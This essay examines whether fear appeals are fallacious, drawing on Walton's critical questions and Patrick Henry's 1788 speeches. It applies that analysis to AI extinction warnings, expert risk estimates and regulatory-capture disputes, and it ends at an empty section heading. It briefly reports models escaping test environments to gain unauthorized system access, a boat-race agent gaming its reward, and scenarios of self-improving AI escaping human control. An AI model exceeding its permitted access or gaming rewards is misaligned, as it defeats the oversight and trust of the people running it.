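# Appeals to fear (argumentum ad metum) and the charge that AI extinction warnings are scaremongering

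## What an appeal to fear is and when it is a fallacy

An appeal to fear is an argument that urges people to do something to avoid an outcome that frightens them. Logicians also call it *argumentum ad metum*, Latin for "argument to fear", and researchers on persuasion call it a "fear appeal". Health agencies use it against smoking, advertisers use it to sell products, and politicians use it against one another. Logic textbooks have often listed it as a fallacy, a common error of reasoning that can pass for a good argument. Over the past half-century, a number of argumentation theorists, who study how people reason in ordinary language, have argued that it can be reasonable when the danger is real and the recommended action would avert it. The dispute bears on warnings that advanced AI could cause human extinction, because people who give them are regularly accused of scaremongering, which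 means spreading fear that the evidence does not warrant or spreading fear for gain.

### The textbook fallacy

The textbook version runs as follows:

- Either P or Q is true.
- Q is frightening.
- Therefore, P is true.

The conclusion does not follow. To infer P from "either P or Q", a reasoner has to know that Q is false, and the fact that Q is frightening does not show that it is false. A patient waiting for test results may know that a lump is either a cyst or a cancer, but her fear of cancer has no bearing on which it is. Often the opening premise is faulty too, because the speaker has left out other possibilities.

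Wishful thinking involves the same mistake. *And then you are left holding the baby*, a paper on arguments of this kind, takes an example from a historian's account of German soldiers captured at Stalingrad. When they faced possible defeat, they fell back on what "we have got to believe". But the fact that defeat would be terrible for them was not evidence that it wouldn't happen.

An appeal to fear can have some force when its conclusion is about what to do. In June 1788, delegates met in Richmond to decide whether Virginia should ratify the US Constitution. Patrick Henry, a hero of the American Revolution, led the opposition and warned that a strong central government would end in tyranny. His argument fits the textbook form: either Virginia rejects the Constitution or Americans will live under a despot; despotism is frightening; therefore Virginia rejects the Constitution. This is worthless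 as a prediction of the vote, but it has some force as advice to the delegates, because people have good reason to avoid a terrible outcome if they can.

### Walton's scheme

Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher, built his account of fear appeals on this difference. In *Scare Tactics* (2000) he gave them a form of their own, which Innocenti (2007), in *Evaluating Fear Appeals*, reproduces and applies to Henry. In slightly simplified wording:

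1. If you do A, then B will happen.
2. B is a very bad outcome from your point of view.
3. B is so bad that it will probably frighten you.

Therefore, you should not do A.

In Henry's case, A is voting to ratify and B is peril for the United States. The conclusion is a "should", so this is practical reasoning, which is about what to do rather than what is true. More exactly, it is an argument from negative consequences, like advising a friend against a drug because it has dangerous side effects. The severity of an outcome cannot make it more likely, but it can make precautions more worthwhile, which is why homeowners insure against fire without believing that their houses will burn down.

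The premise about fright adds no support to the conclusion. *Scaring The Public* (Cummings, 2012) quotes another version of the scheme from Walton's book that omits this premise, and its conclusion is just as well supported. The premise distinguishes a fear appeal from an ordinary argument from consequences, such as a warning about a parking fine.

People can also use this reasoning to argue for action: if you fail to do A, B will happen, so you should do A. Henry's opponents, the Federalists, did this when they told the delegates that without the Constitution the Union would dissolve and "the dogs of war will break loose".

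### The critical questions

An argument of this kind holds only until someone finds a good enough reason against it. Walton therefore pairs it with a standard set of critical questions that a hearer may ask and the speaker must be able to answer. Snoeck Henkemans (2001), in a review of *Scare Tactics*, mentions two: whether there are other ways to avoid the outcome, and whether the recommended action has bad side effects. Three more follow from the premises: whether the outcome is likely, whether it is as bad as claimed, and whether the action would prevent it.

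Henry had the most trouble showing that the dangers he described were likely. He predicted that the president would make himself king, that "the army will salute him monarch", and that the militia would change sides and help. His opponents attacked these as claims about how soldiers and officials would behave, and one called his argument "inconclusive and inaccurate". Walton expects this kind of reply, since hearers who sense that a speaker is exaggerating the probability of a disaster will use the exaggeration as a reason to resist the argument.

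The severity of the danger was less of an issue, since the delegates had recently come through a war against a king and already knew that despotism was bad. Prevention was also less of an issue, because voting against ratification, as Henry urged, would keep Virginia out of the new government, at least for a time.

He was weaker on alternatives, because Virginia could ratify first and press for amendments afterwards. The country took that route and added the Bill of Rights in 1791.

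The Federalists' own fear appeal raised the question about side effects. If rejecting the Constitution would break up the Union, Henry's remedy might be worse than the danger he warned of. "Our state vessel has sprung a leak", one Federalist said, and the choice was to board a new one or "sink into perdition". Each side's fear appeal thus raised a critical question about the other's proposal. The delegates could not settle the matter by refusing to listen to fear, because there was something to fear either way. They had to judge how likely despotism and disunion were, and which was worse.

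### Weak arguments and fallacious ones

If Henry had no good answer on likelihood, Walton would call his argument weak but not yet a fallacy. In the passage that Snoeck Henkemans quotes, Walton reserves that word for a "severe systematic error or tactic of deception" that blocks the goal of the conversation. A speaker who overstates a danger in a three-week debate, with opponents ready to reply, has probably made a weak argument. If the same speaker uses alarm to rush through a vote before anyone can ask a question, he commits a fallacy.

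This makes the verdict depend on what the conversation is for. Walton distinguishes several dialogue types, each with its own goal. David Godden, in a chapter of *The Douglas Walton Reader* (2024), edited by Catherine Hundleby, lists seven. Four of them matter most for fear appeals:

| Dialogue type | Goal | Arguing from feared consequences | Threatening the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical discussion | Resolve a difference of opinion | Out of place | Out of place |
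| Inquiry | Prove or disprove a hypothesis | Out of place | Out of place |
| Deliberation | Choose the best course of action | Legitimate | Out of place |
| Negotiation | Reach a settlement both sides can accept | Legitimate | Acceptable tactic |

As the table shows, the textbook fallacy looks so bad because its conclusion is a claim of fact, and the unpleasantness of a claim is irrelevant to whether it is true. Henry, however, was speaking in a deliberation about what to do, where consequences are the main thing to discuss.

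Walton admits that a real political debate can combine persuasion, negotiation, deliberation and quarreling. When the type of dialogue is unclear, he tells critics to give a conditional verdict, such as that the argument is acceptable if the debate was supposed to be a deliberation but a fallacy if it was supposed to be an inquiry. In a later article, *Dialectical Shifts Underlying Arguments from Consequences* (2009), he developed eight criteria for judging arguments from negative consequences, partly by looking for points where one type of dialogue has shifted into another.

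Innocenti rejects this part of the theory. She argues that critics assign a dialogue type and then hold speakers to its standards, although the speakers may never have recognized or accepted it and may understand their situation better than the critics do. The objection has force for a television interview or a newspaper column, where nobody has agreed on the purpose of the exchange, but less for Richmond, where the delegates knew and said that they had come to decide something. One of them asked whether it was "proper to appeal to the fears of this house" when the question belonged to its judgment. Walton can reply that he is applying a standard the speakers there already held each other to. He can also keep the critical questions without the dialogue types, since the likelihood of a danger does not depend on the kind of conversation.

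### Warnings and threats

For much of the twentieth century, logic textbooks mixed up appeals to fear and threats under the label *argumentum ad baculum*, "argument to the stick". The label first meant an appeal to force. Textbook writers later extended it to threats, and from 1956 some defined it as an appeal to fear.

Walton distinguishes fear appeals, in which the speaker says that something bad will happen, from threat appeals, in which the speaker says that he will make it happen unless the hearer complies. Cummings compares Walton's two schemes and shows that they differ only in the opening premise, where the person making a threat commits to bringing about the bad outcome.

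It can be hard to tell in practice whether an appeal to fear is a fallacy. In a 2014 article, which the *Reader* reprints, Walton discusses a gangster who advises a shopkeeper to pay protection money, explaining that the neighborhood is dangerous and that the last man who refused had his store looted. Walton locates the fallacy in the pretense of friendly advice, which lets the gangster threaten the shopkeeper and deny it afterwards. He does not object to threats as such. A union that threatens to strike during wage talks, for example, is bargaining normally.

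Henry came close to making a threat at least once, when he told the Federalists that "dreadful consequences must follow" if they forced the Constitution "down men's throats". That was a warning if he was only describing public anger, but it would be closer to a threat if he was prepared to lead the resistance.

Snoeck Henkemans thinks Walton's classification of these arguments is inconsistent. Walton groups fear appeals and threat appeals together as "scare tactics", but he also holds that a threat need not be an attempt to frighten anyone. A lender, for example, may simply be informing a debtor that it will have to repossess the car. To include threats, Walton has to define scare tactics as moves that do not necessarily aim to frighten. By that definition, fear appeals need not aim to frighten either, yet he elsewhere calls them calculated tactics of appealing to fear.

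Walton's own words support Snoeck Henkemans's criticism of his classification. Cummings quotes him as saying that a fear appeal is necessarily an intentional attempt to frighten the hearer, but Snoeck Henkemans quotes him as saying, in the same two pages, that it need not be intentional. She adds that his chart of arguments includes the direct use of force, which he concedes is not an argument. She also says that the classification makes little difference to how anyone evaluates fear appeals and threats, because he gives no separate critical questions for the two.

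These are real faults, but most of Walton's method remains sound. A hearer can still ask who would cause the harm, and can put the critical questions to any warning, wherever it falls on the chart. Walton also partly answered another of her complaints, that he had carefully defined the act of threatening and then hardly used the definition. In the 2014 article, identifying acts such as warning, advising and threatening is one step in a ten-step test for fallacies. Shiyang Yu and Frank Zenker, also in the *Reader*, describe a separate list of critical questions for threats, which they based on the conditions for making a threat.

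Snoeck Henkemans's alternative comes from pragma-dialectics, a theory that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed in Amsterdam. They treat a fallacy as a breach of the rules for a critical discussion, an ideal exchange in which two parties try to resolve a difference of opinion. Different scare tactics then break different rules:

- A threat breaks the rule that parties must not stop each other from stating or doubting a position.
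- An appeal that exploits the hearer's fear breaks the rule against defending a position with irrelevant arguments or with means other than argument.
- An attempt to refute a factual claim by pointing to its unwelcome consequences breaks the rule that a defense must use an appropriate form of argument, since it confuses facts with values.

This is tidier than Walton's chart, and it clearly diagnoses the textbook fallacy, which falls under the rule about appropriate forms. It is less helpful with Henry, who roused fear but also gave reasons for it. The critical questions are better for deciding whether those reasons justified the fear.

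*On The Concept "Argumentum Ad Baculum"* (2010), a conference paper, comes to much the same view. It classifies fear appeals by whether they aim to change a belief or bring about an action, and by whether the speaker is giving a warning, a credible threat or an empty threat. The attempts to change beliefs all fail, as in the absurd demand to believe a proposition or have one's sister insulted. Threats aimed at action can fail for several reasons, such as silencing an opponent or turning an argument into a negotiation. Only warnings about what to do have no such defect, and the ordinary critical questions are enough to test them. The paper recommends dropping the label *ad baculum* because, it argues, the label prejudices people against proper warnings by associating them with threats.

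### What the speaker puts at risk

Innocenti also argues, against Walton, that reducing Henry's speeches to three premises leaves out most of what made them compelling. She borrows the "blackmail-bond" model from Jean Goodwin, another argumentation scholar. The "blackmail" is the pressure on the audience, since delegates who dismissed a serious warning from a man of Henry's standing would look careless or unfit to judge. The "bond" is what the speaker stakes. Henry told the convention that posterity would see he had done his utmost to preserve its liberty, and so invited posterity to think less of him if his fears proved groundless.

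On this account, a good fear appeal leads to more discussion. Henry asked the delegates to take time and "deliberate whether the measure be not perilous", for Virginia and for the states that had already ratified. He had tactical reasons to ask, since the Federalists counted eighty-six votes to their opponents' eighty and delay gave him a chance to win over the waverers. Still, the request left his hearers free to examine the danger for themselves, which a speaker trying to rush them into a decision would not want.

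Innocenti (2011), in *A Normative Pragmatic Model of Making Fear Appeals*, shows that the delegates knew they could be blamed for raising fears. Both sides made fear appeals, and both accused the other of scaremongering. One delegate asked, "Are we to be terrified into a belief of its necessity", and another insisted that he did "not wish to frighten the members". Henry, who used the most lurid language, told his opponents that "fear is the passion of slaves". Silence was also risky, because a representative who saw a danger and said nothing would have failed in his duty. Innocenti argues that a warning gains force when the speaker visibly accepts the risk of blame, because the audience can infer that he has looked into the matter. Evidence strengthens this effect. Violent language also increases what the speaker has at stake, but it makes it easier for opponents to accuse him of manipulation,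 as Henry's opponents did.

Innocenti contrasts her model with Michael Pfau's. Pfau holds that a responsible fear appeal in politics draws attention to a danger the public has overlooked and opens a debate about what to do. Innocenti objects that his tests depend on what the audience already fears and what the speaker privately intends. Her own test is based on what people say and commit themselves to in public, which an outsider can check.

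The bond is only modest evidence, though. It suggests that a speaker is sincere and has taken some care, but sincere, careful people are often wrong. It is also weaker evidence when the speaker loses little by being wrong. Henry's reputation, for example, does not seem to have suffered from his warning, even though no president has made himself king. Innocenti counts an argument's logical strength among the signs that it deserves to be taken seriously, so her account works better as an addition to Walton's questions than as a replacement.

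### Fear as a rule of thumb

Cummings is interested in people with little time or inclination to argue back, such as the public that health campaigns address, whereas Innocenti and Walton both picture an audience with time to do so. She points out that people misread percentages and tend to think they are less at risk than their neighbors. One television commercial against drunk driving shows a young man who has killed his girlfriend in a crash, and then a police officer breaking the news to her parents. Statistics on road deaths would be better evidence, but many viewers would misjudge them or assume they applied to somebody else. Cummings argues that fear works here as a heuristic, a mental shortcut that usually leads to a sound decision without much analysis. How much such messages change behavior is a separate question for psychologists.

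Walton accepts that people take this shortcut, which he regards as an abridged form of the full argument, without the critical questions. He thinks people should return to those questions when they have time. Cummings, by contrast, says that shortcuts came first in human evolution and that the need to act quickly justifies them, as when officials impose a quarantine before they fully understand a new disease.

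Her case is persuasive for drunk driving, but for a reason closer to Walton's view than to hers. Researchers had established the danger before anyone made the commercial, and the remedy costs the viewer only a taxi fare. The viewer can safely skip the critical questions because others have already answered them. Henry's audience still had to ask those questions, because nobody had figures on how often presidents become kings and the Federalists were warning that the remedy would lead to war.

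## Is the danger real enough to justify the fear?

Nobody has figures on how often advanced AI causes human extinction, just as the delegates who debated the Constitution in Richmond in 1788 had none on how often presidents become kings. Critics who call extinction warnings scaremongering often start from this lack of data and argue that the danger is too unlikely, or the evidence for it too thin, to justify the fear.

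### The warnings

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories called for treating the danger of human extinction from AI as "a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center wrote in a short preamble that people found it difficult to voice such concerns and that it wanted to "open up discussion".

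The next warning to reach a mass audience came on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His post had over 110 million views when Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that week.

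Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote publicly that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Both men were worried about future systems. Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", GDN Online reported. Coxon told CNN he was scared of AI being able to "make itself more intelligent", according to Zeteo. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. An AI helps build a better AI, which helps build a better one still, until people can no longer follow or control the process. A system that people could no longer control might then attack infrastructure or develop biological weapons.

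### The critics' case

In a 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for serious discussion of "actual risks" instead.

One reason to doubt the warnings is that they do not explain how everyone would die. The 2023 statement does not say, and Coxon's posts go little further. Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, points out that analysts can break a risk down into a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. Here, every human life is exposed, but he thinks "AI" is far too vague to be the hazard.

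The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) makes this argument most forcefully in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He defends Coxon against personal attacks and accepts his posts as good evidence of what people at the labs believe, but doubts that those people have much expertise beyond the technology. Even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, he argues, someone would still have to explain how they would kill every last person, and he says he has never seen anyone do so with any sophistication. He thinks the best attempt is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but he finds it unconvincing on this question.

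Marcus takes the dangers of AI seriously. He signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in development, although he did not sign the extinction statement two months later (CGTN, *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*, 2023). In October 2026 he warned that AI would cost lives (Moriarty, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, 2026). He disputes the inference from a disaster that kills many people to one that kills everybody. That is a good objection to the word "extinction", but a weaker one to taking precautions, since a disaster that killed 1% of humanity would still mean 80 million deaths.

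In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, science writer Philip Ball (2026) attacks the authority of the people giving the warnings. He believes Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but argues that working in the industry makes people worse judges of AI. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might come about, he pointed to a recent hacking incident involving an OpenAI model. Ball says he could have made up that story without inside knowledge. In a longer essay the following month, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he complains that journalists assumed the people making the technology must know best. He thinks the industry has spent years promoting a myth of its own genius and has come to believe it.

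Ball is right that being able to build an AI system does not make someone good at predicting its effects on the world. It is harder to show that insiders predict those effects worse than outsiders do. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, agrees that many lab employees are out of touch and says they work with "a religious energy". But he says that the early believers in AI have been "right again and again" about what it would be able to do, and forecast its progress better than he could have. He adds that this does not make them right about what comes next.

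Ball also complains that Hubinger's 10% seems "plucked out of thin air". Hinton, who has put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%, largely agrees about the method. He told CNN that people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling". The wide range of published estimates supports him. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists estimates from 99.99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, down to the view of Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Elon Musk has said about 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said 10% to 25%, but for a catastrophic outcome, not necessarily extinction. Other estimates include the collapse of civilization or a permanent loss of human control, so averaging the numbers would make little sense.

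These estimates are guesses rather than measurements. But if nobody knows the probability, nobody knows that it is negligible, and a critic who wants the public to ignore the danger is relying on it being negligible.

### "Big bang, low bar"

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price's reply to *Nature*, rests on this point. Price is a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he is hardly neutral, but his argument does not depend on any particular view of AI.

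He starts from the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it must be before people can safely ignore it. Institutions already set the burden of proof according to which error would do more harm. Emergency rooms treat many people for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be something else, because sending home a real victim is a much worse mistake. Criminal courts lean the other way and let some guilty people go free, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

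New risks are harder to judge because there is no long record of failures to learn from. Price advises listening to experts, especially when their message is unwelcome. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials objected to a delay, and the company's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA's managers later told the official inquiry that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the inquiry, found that NASA's engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

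AI could kill all eight billion people, so Price suggests a stricter standard, that of commercial aviation. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk of human extinction.

Hubinger's estimate is a million times higher than the aviation limit. Even if he is exaggerating a thousandfold, the risk is 1 in 10,000, which is still a thousand times over the limit. The comparison is loose, because the aviation figure is for a single flight and Hubinger's is for a decade. At Price's rate, airlines have about thirty serious accidents a decade and keep operating, but extinction would be permanent, which is a reason to set an even stricter limit for extinction risk.

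Price concludes that anyone who wants to set the danger aside must be extremely confident that it is not real. He doubts that the editors of *Nature* had the expertise to be that confident, and he calls their dismissal "little short of reckless". He accepts that both sides include major figures, but denies that the two sides carry the same burden of proof.

### What a given probability justifies

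Price's principle concerns which dangers deserve attention. To decide whether to do something about one, people also need to know what the action would achieve and what it would cost. A simple test is to multiply three numbers:

expected benefit = probability of the disaster × share of the risk that the action removes × size of the loss

The action is worth taking if the result is greater than its cost.

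Suppose that a worldwide safety policy would cost $1 trillion and remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. Suppose also that each of eight billion lives is worth $1 million, so the loss from extinction would be $8,000 trillion. These values are only illustrative.

| Probability of extinction without the policy | Expected benefit | Worth $1 trillion? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $80 trillion | Yes |
| 1% | $8 trillion | Yes |
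| 0.1% | $0.8 trillion | No, narrowly |
| 1 in 10 million | $80 million | No |

The policy breaks even at a risk of 1 in 800. Hubinger and a critic who put the risk at only 1% could therefore both support it, even though Hubinger's estimate is ten times the critic's.

The answer depends just as much on how well the policy works. If it removed only a hundredth of the risk, the break-even point would rise to 1 in 80, and the critic would have to oppose it. If it removed none, no probability could justify it. Some policies might even increase the danger, for example by holding back careful developers while reckless ones went ahead.

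Cheap measures can be worth taking at much lower probabilities. A $100 million research program that removed only a thousandth of the risk would be worth funding at any probability above 1 in 80,000. So a danger can deserve investigation even when it is far too unlikely to justify a drastic remedy. Price's low bar gives people a reason to investigate the claim that AI will kill everyone by 2030, but no reason to believe it.

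### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd results. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always raise the promised reward until the calculation favors handing over the wallet. Price considers the same worry about his own principle, that if tiny probabilities matter, a big enough imagined disaster could justify prohibiting almost anything.

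A weakness of the calculation above is that it counts only people alive today. If counting future generations made the loss a million times larger, the trillion-dollar policy would break even at a probability of 1 in 800 million, and hardly anyone could be confident that the true probability was lower.

Price answers that, in practice, people have to consider the expertise of whoever is raising the alarm, and a stranger in the street has none. He also says the objection does not apply to AI, because the probabilities that experts claim are "very far from tiny".

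The second answer depends on whether the estimates are credible. A mugger could also claim a 10% chance of paying up, and nobody would believe him. Price needs the experts' gut feelings to count as some evidence, even if they are not measurements. He argues that planners often have to work with rough judgments, as the *Challenger* engineers did. But those engineers had designed the part they expected to fail, as Price acknowledges, whereas nobody has yet built a superintelligence. The weight the estimates deserve therefore depends partly on how widely experts share them and on what AI systems have done.

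### Where experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks "are generally overstated", so at least about a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, and holding both is close to what Price recommends.

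Field found that the experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people would always be able to control and one that expected future systems to act as agents with drives of their own. The least concerned experts also tended to know the least about AI safety research. Field takes this as a sign that better explanations might change minds, but people who already find the danger plausible may be more likely to read about it. The sample is also weak, since only one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship program.

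Field cites a much larger survey, in which the research project AI Impacts polled thousands of authors from a leading AI conference. Roughly 40% of them saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. Hubinger's number is therefore not unusual, although "catastrophic" covers more than extinction. These experts are also a far better source than a stranger asking for a wallet.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. That year's International AI Safety Report concluded that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. To do that, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. That summer, however, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, PBS reported.

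Critics see those incidents as security failures. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball quotes, says that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left its model a route to the internet. She adds that staff could have switched the system off at any time if they had been paying attention. Security experts whom Hall interviewed for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* called for tighter oversight rather than panic. But even on Mitchell's account, the incidents are relevant to the warnings. An off switch gives little protection if nobody notices when to use it, and developers could be just as careless with stronger systems. The incidents still do not provide the step that Marcus asks for, from a system that breaks into computers to one that kills everybody.

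Much of the remaining disagreement is about self-improvement. Lambert expects AI to speed up research without causing an intelligence explosion, because its abilities are uneven and because people and organizations will continue to slow research down. He considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but considers cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and AI-assisted biological attacks likely enough to discuss. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, is more worried. If developers build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects people to "permanently lose control of it" and says "most people could die". Lambert gives good reasons to expect slower progress, but by Price's standard he would need to be nearly certain of slower progress to leave extinction out of the discussion.

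### Putting the critical questions to the warnings

Walton's critical questions, which any fear appeal has to answer, show how much the two warnings leave open:

| Critical question | The 2023 statement | Coxon's posts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the outcome likely? | No estimate; relies on who signed | Reports what AI developers believe; Hubinger adds a number |
| Is it as bad as claimed? | Yes | Yes |
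| Would the action prevent it? | Names no specific action | Suggests a temporary ban, with little detail |
| Are there other ways to avoid it? | Does not address this | Leaves other measures open |
| Does the action have bad side effects? | Does not address this | Concedes that it would be costly |

The 2023 statement fully answers only the question about severity. For likelihood, it relies on the standing of its signatories, which should carry some weight with readers who accept Price's advice about experts and less with those who accept Ball's. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) goes a little further on remedies. In it Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, calls for guardrails, new institutions and international cooperation like the efforts to prevent nuclear war. None of this would help a legislator choose between two bills. But the statement is mainly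 a call for attention, which takes little effort to give, so even a small probability of extinction is enough to justify it.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Coxon was vague, gave no proof and did not say what the public should do. She is right that he gave no proof, but he did suggest a remedy. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes a later post in Coxon's thread, where he says that a solution may require "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

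A ban like that would require far greater sacrifices than attention to the danger does, so justifying it requires either a higher probability of disaster or good evidence that the ban would work. Coxon himself identifies the main obstacle when he says that Anthropic keeps racing because it believes "no one else will act responsibly". A ban that bound only one company or one country might remove very little of the risk.

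Other proposals are less drastic than Coxon's ban. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but he proposed slowing development rather than halting it. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, doubts that today's kind of AI agent can become superintelligent on its own. He wants companies to stop developing one especially hazardous type, which runs unsupervised for days with access to hacking tools, and he thinks this would cost them almost no revenue. Newport's plan could pass the test at a much lower probability than Coxon's ban. But it would do less about the danger that Coxon and Hubinger have in mind, unless self-improving AI can only come from the kind of agent Newport wants to stop.

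## Do the warnings serve the people who issue them?

Some of the people who warn that AI could kill everyone run the companies that build it, and critics suspect them of profiting from the fear. One accusation is regulatory capture, in which firms shape their industry's rules to suit themselves, for instance by burdening smaller rivals. Another is that the warnings work as advertising, because a technology that could end civilization sounds powerful enough to be worth buying.

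### The quarrel of October 2025

A White House official made the charge of regulatory capture in October 2025, after a speech by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Clark compared the public to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. But people who turn the light on AI, he said, find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

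Clark argued that AI would keep improving as developers gave it more computing power, and that developers "grow" these systems without fully understanding them. He recalled a program that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had worked with at OpenAI in 2016. It was supposed to win a boat race in a video game, but it learned to drive in circles, crashing and catching fire, because hitting the same target repeatedly earned more points than finishing. He thinks today's language models have the same basic problem, since their training rewards only an approximation of what developers want. He also saw early signs of AI helping to design its successors. All this left him "deeply afraid", though still hopeful that people could solve the problem.

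As a remedy, he proposed that AI companies tell more people about their worries, and that the public force the companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misbehaving systems. He added that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious listener could take as a plan to exploit fear.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, responded on October 14, writing that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes him as blaming the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups.

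Clark and Sacks traded posts online (PYMNTS, *Tensions Flare Between White House and Anthropic Over AI Regulation*, 2025). A week later, Amodei replied for the company in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that AI's effects on society should be a matter of "policy over politics" and that Anthropic and the administration wanted the same thing (quoted in Nextgov, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, 2025). He also noted that Anthropic had praised some of President Trump's executive orders (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official*, 2025). But a company can agree with a president on many things and still want rules that hurt its competitors.

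The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Nolan (2025) notes in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman's firm, Greylock, had invested in the company. Sacks responded by accusing Hoffman of funding "dirty tricks" against Trump, and Elon Musk, who runs a rival lab, endorsed Sacks. Readers had little reason to trust either Hoffman or Musk on the subject.

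Anthropic's record on legislation is more informative. Nolan reports that it was the only major lab to support SB 53, a California law that requires more transparency from leading AI companies. Supporting a law aimed at the leaders would be an odd way to hurt startups. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, wrote that in his experience of judging corporate claims, Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

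### Could the labs just slow down?

On September 12, 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Amodei called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed putting independent evaluators inside every leading lab, setting common limits on how fast companies in democratic countries advance, and seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. He committed Anthropic to the evaluators immediately. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

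Sacks, who had left his post as czar in March but still advised the president, replied that the labs could go ahead without the government. The "easiest way not to build superintelligence", he wrote, was for them to agree not to build it. Constantin (*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026) reports that Sacks also accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". He objected to any approval process that would replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause.

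Sacks is right that a lab needs no permission to slow down alone, but it would lose business to its rivals, and slowing one lab, like banning one company, might do little about the danger. An agreement among all the labs would do more, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and needed government support. Sacks was therefore urging the labs to agree while refusing them the legal protection that Amodei thought an agreement might require. If Sacks is right that they don't need it, the labs can't use antitrust law as an excuse for racing.

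Dave Karpf's version of the capture charge is harder to answer because it doesn't require anyone to be lying. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei believes what he says, but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require other companies to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, and says that if they earned much less than the engineers working beside them, they would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

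Karpf and Sacks want opposite remedies. Sacks would rely on liability and market pressure, while Karpf wants the government to enforce rules that the industry has not written. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026), like Karpf, supports regulation but does not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The November proposals

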